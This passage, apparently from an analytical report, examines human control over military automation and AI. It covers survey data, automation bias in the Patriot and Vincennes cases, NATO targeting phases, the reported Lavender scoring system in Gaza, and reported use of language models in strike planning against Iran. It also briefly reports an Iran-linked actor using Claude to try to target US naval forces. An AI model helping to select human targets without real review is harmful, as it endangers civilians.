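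In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation increased, and a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries. But its average rating was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper at one point wrongly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Most of these publics were therefore uneasy about autonomous killing but did not reject it outright.

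Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death. This objection was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. It predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but much less strongly than belief in AI's benefits for society predicted higher support.

The wording probably made the system more acceptable to respondents. They read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", with no mention of attacks on individual people or the possibility of killing civilians. Each combination of lethality and automation also had only one example, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. Someone may like software that recommends evacuation routes because evacuation is good, however automated the software is.

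A better survey wouldn't settle whether the weapons are wrong. Most people in a country could approve of a weapon because it protects their soldiers, even though it endangers civilians elsewhere who have no say. Majorities have also supported practices that were wrong at the time, such as slavery. Governments have good reasons to consider their citizens' views, and the law of war itself refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". But a rating on a seven-point scale doesn't show whether someone has considered the surrendering soldiers, the officer who may take the blame, or the lives that a more accurate weapon might save. Judging whether those considerations justify the weapon requires weighing them directly.

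## How operators behave when machines propose or act

Proposals for meaningful human control assume that people who have information and authority will use them to judge an attack. In her 2016 testimony, Suchman said autonomous weapons might bypass meaningful human control, but she worried more that they "could render it impossible". Judging whether an attack is lawful takes time, but armies automate to fight faster, which leaves less time for judgement.

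A person in or on the loop may have little real control because of time pressure, automation bias, or the loss of skill and attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely needs help. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

### Accepting what the machine proposes

An operator with automation bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a danger because the machine didn't report it. Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, draws on Sharkey to explain why. People deliberate about important or unfamiliar decisions but use quick, automatic reasoning for routine ones. This reasoning fits partial information into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. A label such as "enemy missile" gives a hurried operator a ready explanation and little reason to look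 for another.

Operators are sometimes right to rely on a machine. If software identifies aircraft correctly 999 times in 1,000 and its operator does so 900 times, she will usually do better to accept its answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore define automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. They call the opposite error, rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence for following it, algorithm aversion.

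Even justified reliance is a problem for human control, because an operator who accepts every answer has no more control than the person pressing the fire button in Article 36's example.

### Losing skill and attention

According to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), air defence operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. Suppose a supervisor sees ten alerts per shift and the system is wrong about one alert in 1,000. On average, she will see one error in 100 shifts. In the other 99, she learns that checking is wasted effort, and she gets little practice at identifying aircraft herself. When an error does occur, it will probably involve a situation the designers didn't foresee, so she will need more skill than usual.

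Bode and Watts call an operator who passively monitors a console a "warm body", a phrase they borrow from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked for many years on the Patriot, an American air defence system. Schwarz gives a civilian example, a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car's software failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, relying on the software, had become distracted, so neither braked in time.

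### How many seconds remain

A ship's crew may have little time to respond to a missile approaching just above the waves. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 3 metres only after it comes over the horizon, about 25 kilometres away. At its published speed of about 315 metres per second, the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, would cover that distance in about 80 seconds.

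The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so that a gun can still try if the interceptor misses. At an average speed of 600 metres per second, the interceptor needs about 8 seconds to get there. The defensive system also needs time to track the missile and prepare to fire. Bode and Watts report that several short-range systems take about 6 seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode, so the calculation allows about 6 seconds for this step.

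| | Exocet, detected at 25 km | Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | Exocet, detected at 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 5 km away | 63 s | 22 s | 22 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| System's reaction | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 49 s | 8 s | 8 s |

An officer with 49 seconds could ask another ship what it sees, but with 8 seconds she could do little more than carry out a decision she had made in advance. Detecting a missile late shortens her time as much as facing one nearly three times as fast. She would have even less time for each missile if several arrived together.

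People who fire a weapon themselves can also misjudge a target when they have little time to decide. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attacks on bases in Iraq, and an Iranian commander said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and couldn't reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them.

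### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them and displays them as symbols. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to use force. In automatic mode, once the operators have made the system ready to fire, it can fire without further human action, and they have a few seconds to stop it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, so they fired, killing both airmen in the jet. A Patriot later mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot bombed the battery's radar. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

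The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado attributed it to both the machine and its users. According to Bode and Watts, the causes included the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the crew's training and firing doctrine, and the fact that the battery was operating by itself. The board also listed the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the American inquiry. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor systems for telling friend from enemy and a failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's remark that the underlying problem was "not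 exactly a surprise" and its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it.

Even so, the board called the Patriot a "substantial success", Fox News reported, because it had apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting the two allied aircraft, two of its 11 engagements (18%) were against its own side, a rate the US Army considered unacceptable. The sample is very small, but the error was serious in a war where nearly all the aircraft in the sky belonged to the coalition.

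The army's confidence in automation had come partly from the 1991 Gulf War. Officials claimed the Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those it fired at Israel, but a congressional investigation later put the figure below 9%. Bode and Watts report that the army nevertheless reduced its crews' training and experience between the two wars. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado. The loss of skill therefore resulted partly from policy, and not only from the psychology of watching a screen.

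It is also unclear whether the crew that fired on the Tornado showed automation bias. They checked the software's classification by asking the aircraft to identify itself, and its silence seemed to confirm the classification. E-International Relations argues that the crew were in the loop but lacked the information to doubt the system competently. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but only with no positive sign that the object was friendly and while believing that it was coming to destroy their radar.

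After the shootdowns, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific approval from the air force's controlling authority before firing. This gave a human with a wider view of the battle a chance to stop a mistake. Hawley said the requirement also "took Patriot out of the fight", because approval took too long when the target was a ballistic missile.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a computerised system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and controls weapons. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. They mistook it for an F-14 fighter, got no answer to their radio warnings, and told the captain that it was descending. He decided to fire about four minutes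 after the airliner first appeared on radar.

Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing. Bode and Watts recount that the Pentagon's investigation found Aegis had "performed as designed". The system couldn't determine an aircraft's type, so the crew had to judge what the airliner was. An officer responsible for air defence could have checked the altitude but didn't. The investigators thought combat stress was probably a significant factor, and noted how little time the captain had.

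This was almost the opposite of automation bias. If the crew had relied on the altitude that Aegis displayed, they would have had good reason to hold fire. Some analysts therefore call the case "under-trust", in which people ignore relevant information from a machine.

The way the system labelled aircraft may still have contributed to the mistake. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. The number 4474 passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. This is a plausible explanation for the false report, although accounts still conflict.

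The Sides received the same radar data but didn't have Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. But the Vincennes was also in the middle of a gunfight, with the aircraft flying towards it, so the comparison doesn't show that a less automated ship left more room for judgement.

The crew's expectations mattered too. In May 1987, the captain of the American frigate USS Stark chose not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had observed for an hour. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave captains more freedom to fire first. A crew expecting an attack could easily take the airliner's silence as hostile, though its pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used. A rule requiring a human decision wouldn't have saved the passengers, because a human captain decided to fire on the airliner.

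### Whether practice has set a low standard

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and examined how people worked with four systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems with such functions. Bode and Watts argue that decades of use have created an unspoken norm by which militaries consider someone sufficiently in control if they watch a screen and have a few seconds to object.

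If they are right, armies are already following a lower standard of control than the one diplomats are negotiating. E-International Relations adds that a stricter norm is harder to agree on when nobody has openly stated or defended the existing one.

The catalogue is good evidence that many systems can react too quickly for people to deliberate, but weaker evidence of what crews do, because public sources are often incomplete about how armies use these systems. The detailed cases are also all failures, so they can't show how often operators correctly overrule a machine, and automation wasn't clearly the main cause of every failure. The Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, seems to have been operating without the command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it, so its crew may not have known what they were firing at.

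Conclusions about missile defence also don't extend easily to other uses of force. A government may accept six-second reactions against incoming missiles because slower ones would be useless, and still insist on more control over attacks on people. The approval rule for the Patriot shows that a military can tighten control after a failure, even when doing so has drawbacks. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes in tactics, but point out that these haven't led militaries to reconsider whether to keep automating.

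### An experiment in nine countries

An experiment can separate automation bias from stress, poor training and bad displays, which accident reports can't do. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they were representative of urban adults.

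The participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or completely obscured aeroplane. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

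Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will contradict the participant half the time. Assuming that almost nobody switched after advice that agreed with them, participants followed the advice in nearly half of the disagreements.

To measure knowledge of AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined a short quiz with questions about people's familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The rate of switching after AI advice first rose with this background and then fell, as their statistical model estimates:

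| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts are better at judging when to rely on it. The rise and fall fit this explanation, but the estimates for the most knowledgeable people are less certain than the table suggests, because only 25 of the 9,016 people in the final sample answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

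People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The most accurate people also paid more attention to how the AI was described, as an army would want operators to do. They changed their answers about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it wasn't.

But participants who switched their answers weren't necessarily showing automation bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was often sensible to consider another answer. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but nobody had told the participants that. The experiment therefore shows what makes people more or less willing to follow a machine, but not how much of their reliance was excessive.

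Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable participants because fairly junior soldiers would do such a task. That seems reasonable for a basic study of how people respond to advice. But soldiers train for longer than five rounds, work in teams, and know that a wrong answer could kill someone. These differences could make them more careful, or more willing to follow a system their superiors have told them to trust.

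### Whether the systems change moral judgement

Schwarz might not be satisfied even if a crew caught most of a machine's errors. Like Suchman and Weber, she treats a weapon system and its operator as one arrangement, and she argues that an AI system influences how the operator thinks about killing.

Her argument relies on Fischer and Ravizza's condition that a person is responsible only if they decide by a process that is their own. The system affects that process by selecting and categorizing the facts the operator sees. It also suggests what to do next, at a pace that encourages action over reflection.

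An operator usually can't tell how the system reached its suggestion. Schwarz cites a neural network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow in the background. She adds that an operator who knows a human commander's experience and prejudices may notice that his orders put dark-skinned people at greater risk, and object, but may never notice when a bias in a machine's training data has the same effect. This concern also applies when a person makes the final decision, as with the targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza.

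Schwarz expects people who rely on these systems to gradually lose some of their ability to make moral decisions about killing. She also cites a 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel in particular attributed a mind and agency to autonomous weapons. People who think the machine is making the decision may feel less need to make it themselves. The thesis measured perceptions, though, and doesn't show that anyone fired when they should have refused.

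The argument about information is persuasive, and the Tornado case supports it. The crew reasoned about a missile because the software had presented them with one. The claim about moral de-skilling has less support. Schwarz doesn't present evidence that follows soldiers over time and compares them with others who did similar work without AI. Armies also influenced soldiers' moral judgement long before they had computers, through drill, rank and euphemisms for killing. Showing that AI is worse would require evidence that it leaves people less able to question a target than they were before.

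Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a moral decision requires. But she still thinks meaningful human control is a useful legal safeguard because it preserves some human involvement.

### What training and design can do

Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome some of these problems, but she replies that frequent software updates may prevent operators from forming a reliable idea of how the system behaves. An army could delay updates during operations and retrain its crews after each one, but it would then have to use older software for longer, which may be a problem when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

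The nine-country experiment provides some support for training. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where participants changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, after AI advice. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about 50% of these changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. But the experiment didn't randomly assign people to learn about AI, so the more knowledgeable participants may have done better for other reasons. A stronger test would train some crews and not others, then give both groups misleading advice.

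Better displays can remove some causes of error. After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy began a seven-year research project that led to changes in how Aegis presents information. Bode and Watts also describe an infrared camera for the Crotale, a French air defence system. Thales, which makes and sells the camera, says it lets operators distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is there. The Patriot crew needed an independent source of information like this when the Tornado didn't reply.

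Designers could also make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn had participants in their experiment do this, but didn't test whether it made them less likely to accept bad advice. It would at least show the army when the operator and the machine disagreed, but it would take time, so it would suit a planned attack better than missile defence.

With enough time and some independent reason for doubt, people can reject a machine's conclusion even when the stakes are enormous. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a warning system's report of an American nuclear attack. He thought a real attack would involve more than the handful of missiles the system reported. His case shows that people don't always defer to machines, though one officer's good judgement doesn't show how others would behave.

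Armies can test whether their crews notice a machine's errors by planting false classifications in exercises and counting how many the operators catch. The exercises would have to include the fatigue and boredom of real service, because operators who expect a trick will check more carefully than usual. If a crew catches only 2 of 100 planted errors, its right to veto an attack does very little to protect civilians.

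Eight seconds is too little time to investigate, whatever the operator's training or display. Bode and Watts want operators to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. With so little time, operators have to do most of this before the missile appears, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may attack. This may be adequate on an empty sea. In the Strait of Hormuz, with an airport nearby and airliners crossing overhead, a commander would need to know the flight schedules and keep the automatic mode from firing at anything that could be an airliner.

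## Human control when software recommends the targets

A treaty on autonomous weapons can set rules for a ship's officer who has eight seconds to stop a missile launch, because she is operating a weapon. Suppose instead that software in a headquarters proposes a house as a target, an analyst approves it, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb on it. This isn't an autonomous weapon under any of the official definitions, because people decided to attack the house. But the software may have determined which houses people considered attacking.

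An army complies with a rule about weapons that select their own targets if an analyst must approve the software's proposed target before a strike, even if she knows as little as the person at the fire button in Article 36's example. Whether she has any real control depends on what other people and programs did before the proposal reached her.

### From a war aim to a bomb

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes that earlier work in NATO operations. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, joined targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than 50 practitioners for research that two Dutch ministries commissioned. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice. Doctrine describes how armies intend to work, but an army under pressure may skip steps.

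Targeting starts with objectives. Political leaders decide to use force and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. A commander turns their aims into military tasks and passes on limits, including those on civilian harm. Ekelhof expected planners to use AI to run hundreds or even millions of simulations of how attacks might affect an enemy's networks. Simulations can help a commander choose between plans, but people still have to decide the campaign's objectives.

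In the next stage, target development, analysts study a whole enemy system, such as the fuel supply, to find the parts whose loss would matter most. This can take months. A strike on the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a huge fire, endanger the people nearby, and ruin a plant that the attacker may later have to pay for. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the attack would be lawful and serve the objectives. Specialists then present the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

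Software's role in this phase began with drone video. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to label what appears in the footage, because analysts were spending 80% of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Newer systems reportedly propose and rank targets.

Lawyers review targets during target development. In the third phase, staff choose a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Software has long helped with both. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that a newer American system also recommends weapons, based on stocks and past results, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The commander still has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. If the estimate leaves out a family sheltering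 in the basement, she may approve an attack she would otherwise consider disproportionate.

In the fourth phase, the commander gives final approval and assigns targets to air, land or sea forces. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon official demonstrating software that weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options. In the fifth phase, the assigned unit plans and carries out the attack. The debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on this phase because a weapon's own software can choose a target only after someone has launched the weapon.

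Finally, staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful. Software can help analyse strike results, but Ekelhof notes that civilian deaths may not be visible from the air and that someone may have to visit the site. If nobody does, mistakes go uncounted, and the software that proposed the targets will look more accurate than it is.

### How little the pilot may decide

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes a single mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off she receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and a recommendation of which bombs to use. She flies to the area, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and she presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. She probably does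 not see the compound, and she never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

This is routine bombing from a crewed aircraft, which few people would call uncontrolled. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether the pilot herself has meaningful control. Unlike the person at the fire button, the pilot knows what the target is and what her bombs should do to it, but she relies on other people for nearly all of that knowledge. Ekelhof therefore recommends asking how the whole military organisation controls its targeting decisions. Her answer is "distributed control", meaning that many people exercise control in different phases.

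CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that focusing on human control of the trigger would not adequately protect civilians. It also recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. The same reasoning can also support the use of autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that states may lawfully use them in many situations if they follow targeting steps like NATO's and people make the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

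But distributed control isn't necessarily adequate. Suppose three people review a target, and each would catch half of all mistakes. If they work from independent information, one mistake in eight gets past all of them. If they all rely on the same label from the same program, and so miss the same mistakes, one in two gets through, even though three people approved the target. Ekelhof warns that a decision at one point in the chain limits what people can decide later, and that software which chooses the data people see can influence targeting at least as much as software in a weapon.

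She also explains why armies want such software. In the Balkans in the late 1990s and in Libya in 2011, NATO members learned that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Software that produces targets faster solves that problem, but unless the army also adds reviewers, each target gets less human attention.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described what happens when an army wants far more targets than its analysts can prepare. Their joint investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024), drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

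According to the officers, the Lavender program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for similar characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit describes a similar machine and lists characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. One officer pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

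A person becomes a target only when their score passes a threshold that someone has set. One officer, whom the investigation calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers. Whoever set the definition and the threshold therefore affected far more people than an analyst reviewing one name.

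The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

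At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours to review, which ten analysts could finish in three working days. At 30 minutes each, they would take 18,500 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work for the same ten analysts. If the reported error rate of 10% applied to every name, the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number could be higher, because a sample taken at one threshold doesn't show the error rate at a lower one. Not everyone on the list was necessarily attacked. But checking that a person was male couldn't reveal that the system had misidentified him. B. said such misidentifications happened often, for example when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

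In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by the Guardian, the Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It says that analysts must independently verify every target and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

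The two accounts of verification could both be true, because the statement describes what the military's directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts directly contradict each other about whether the software predicted who was a militant. Besides its unnamed sources, +972 Magazine has footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that Israel had such a system, but not the figures of 20 seconds and 37,000 names.

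RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This casts doubt on the tools but doesn't establish how long anyone spent reviewing a name. The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. One said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others said the army didn't approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in.

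If the officers are right, people made several of the deadliest decisions. Commanders chose to treat every Hamas fighter as a target regardless of rank, to bomb them at home, and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. The software made it practical to apply such a policy to tens of thousands of people.

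B. also defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". This resembles Arkin's argument for robots, but a program's lack of emotion doesn't correct a definition of "militant" that includes civil defence workers.

### Language models in the war on Iran

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, have since become part of targeting. The best-documented case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and was built by the data company Palantir.

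Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the government was then phasing out after a dispute over the military's terms of use. Two unnamed people familiar with the process told the Post that the system had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. It also analysed the results of strikes. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and both companies declined to comment. Newsmax reports that Claude was meant to let a much wider range of users work with Maven in ordinary language.

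Claude may not have been the only such model. A senior Pentagon official claimed that the military had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in attacks on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had also used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

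Press reports provide good evidence that the American military used a language model in planning strikes, but they don't separate the model's role from that of Maven's other software. They also don't include the figures that would matter most for human control, which are how long people spent on each proposal and how many proposals they rejected.

The pace of the attacks doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully or barely at all. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, that was one target every 86 seconds or less on average. But many teams work at once, and analysts may have prepared some targets, such as air bases, years before.

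The quality of the review is still a concern. Scharre told the Post that AI lets the military develop targets at "machine speed", but that people must check its output because it makes mistakes. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of why a building is a target, which a hurried analyst may find harder to doubt than a bare score. David Leslie, an ethicist who has watched demonstrations of military AI, told the Guardian that people may feel detached from a strike when a machine has done the thinking for them.

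On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in southern Iran that appeared to be close to a barracks. Iranian state media reported 165 deaths, a figure nobody had independently verified at the time. Investigators of such a strike would need to know whether software had proposed the target, how old its information was, and who had checked it. They could find out only if the military had kept a record of each step.

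Software can also make the earliest phase of targeting easier to neglect. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily operations can fall into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". Nearly nine months into the war, with Iran still attacking American forces, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Even a reviewer who checked every target perfectly might not know whether destroying those targets would help end the war.

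### Whether control rules should cover a list of 100 targets

Suppose software identifies 100 buildings as rocket storage sites and is wrong about ten of them. An analyst must approve or reject each one before ordinary aircraft attack it. If she has 20 seconds per building and sees only a photograph, an address and a confidence score, she finishes in 33 minutes and catches none of the errors. If she has 30 minutes per building, the original intelligence and an independent source to check it against, the work takes 50 hours and she catches eight of the ten.

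| Position | 20 seconds per building | 30 minutes per building |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the control requirement to decision support | Forbids it | Permits it, if she is free to reject targets |
| Keep the requirement to weapons | The requirement doesn't apply; existing law does | The same |
| Examine how people and machines share agency | Places it near the machine end of a spectrum and asks whether that is acceptable | Places it nearer the human end, though software still chose the 100 buildings |

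The case for extending the requirement is that the people in the ten buildings face the same danger whether a munition or an analyst's software picked them. Article 36's original demand for adequate information and a positive human action would apply to the analyst with little change. Sharkey would object even to the 30-minute version, because the program selects the buildings. That objection seems too strict if the analyst really investigates each one.

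It is hard to define what counts as decision support. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all influence targeting, and a rule covering them all would cover nearly everything a modern headquarters does. A narrower rule could cover software that proposes or ranks particular people or objects for attack, or that estimates how many civilians are near them. It could require evidence from outside the software, a minimum review time, and records of how many proposals analysts reject. Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance, but an army could at least use the records to check its own.

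Supporters of a rule limited to weapons can argue that if software only supports an analyst's decision, it is already clear who is legally responsible, and the analyst can catch the software's mistakes. Ekelhof reports this reasoning as one explanation for the debate's narrow focus. Supporters can also point out that a commander can give the analyst another day to assess a building, which doesn't move, but nobody can slow down an incoming missile. A narrow treaty may also be easier to agree on, and the duty to verify targets applies whatever software an army uses.

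That duty requires only what is feasible, however, and 20 seconds may be all that is feasible if the analyst's superiors demand 100 decisions in a morning. Protocol I also contains a less familiar duty: an attacker who can choose between several objectives offering a similar advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An analyst who sees only the software's list can't know that an isolated depot left off it would have served just as well. And if only weapons need meaningful human control, an army can satisfy the treaty by replacing an autonomous munition with software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The army might then have to give up a munition that searches an empty patch of sea, but could keep a system that sends bombs to ten wrong addresses in a city.

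Bode, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wants to shift attention from control to agency. She argues that when people work with AI, agency arises from their interaction and is distributed between them, much as Suchman and Weber claim about autonomy. Ways of working with AI range from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that give more weight to the machine's output. She wants militaries to identify where their practices fall in this range, decide which are acceptable, and write guidelines accordingly.

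In the case of the 100 buildings, this approach covers the analyst and the people who labelled the training data, chose the threshold, and decided how many targets she must review in a day. It can also reveal gradual change. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, comparing a map drawn at the start of the war with one drawn three weeks later would have shown that the review had shrunk from an examination of the evidence to a check on whether the target was a man.

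Its weakness is that a spectrum doesn't set a limit. Two armies could place the 20-second review at the same point on the spectrum, and one could ban it while the other called it efficient. Talk of "machine agency" might also give a commander an excuse, although Bode doesn't intend that. She stresses that international law has to be addressed to humans, and that recognising distributed agency doesn't mean giving up the demand for high-quality human judgement. She treats distributed agency as a fact that militaries have to manage, not as a goal.

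Her proposal therefore works better as a way to design a control requirement than as a replacement for one. She suggests, for example, that relying more on the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. A narrower requirement needs roughly that distinction, and under it the analyst's 20 seconds per building would not be enough. But if the requirement covers only the analyst, an army could give her 30 minutes per building and still lower the threshold whenever it ran short of targets. The person who sets the threshold would also need to justify it before the list reaches the analyst.

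## How human control is written into treaty drafts and national policy

The treaty talks in Geneva deal with weapons that select targets themselves, so they wouldn't apply to the officer who sets that threshold. Even for those weapons, neither the principles that states adopted in 2019 nor their December 2025 draft uses the phrase "meaningful human control." Diplomats have spent more than a decade looking for other words that every government could accept. Some of these substitutions determine whether an army has to change anything, even if they look minor.

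### From "interaction" to "control"

States held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates discussed Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" from the start, but the group omitted it from the first principles it agreed, the eleven guiding principles of 2019. These principles, reprinted in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, mention a "chain of human command and control", meaning the military hierarchy. The only provision for the weapon itself is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could claim that its engineers had supplied it years before any attack.

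At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but the proposal won little support. The conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

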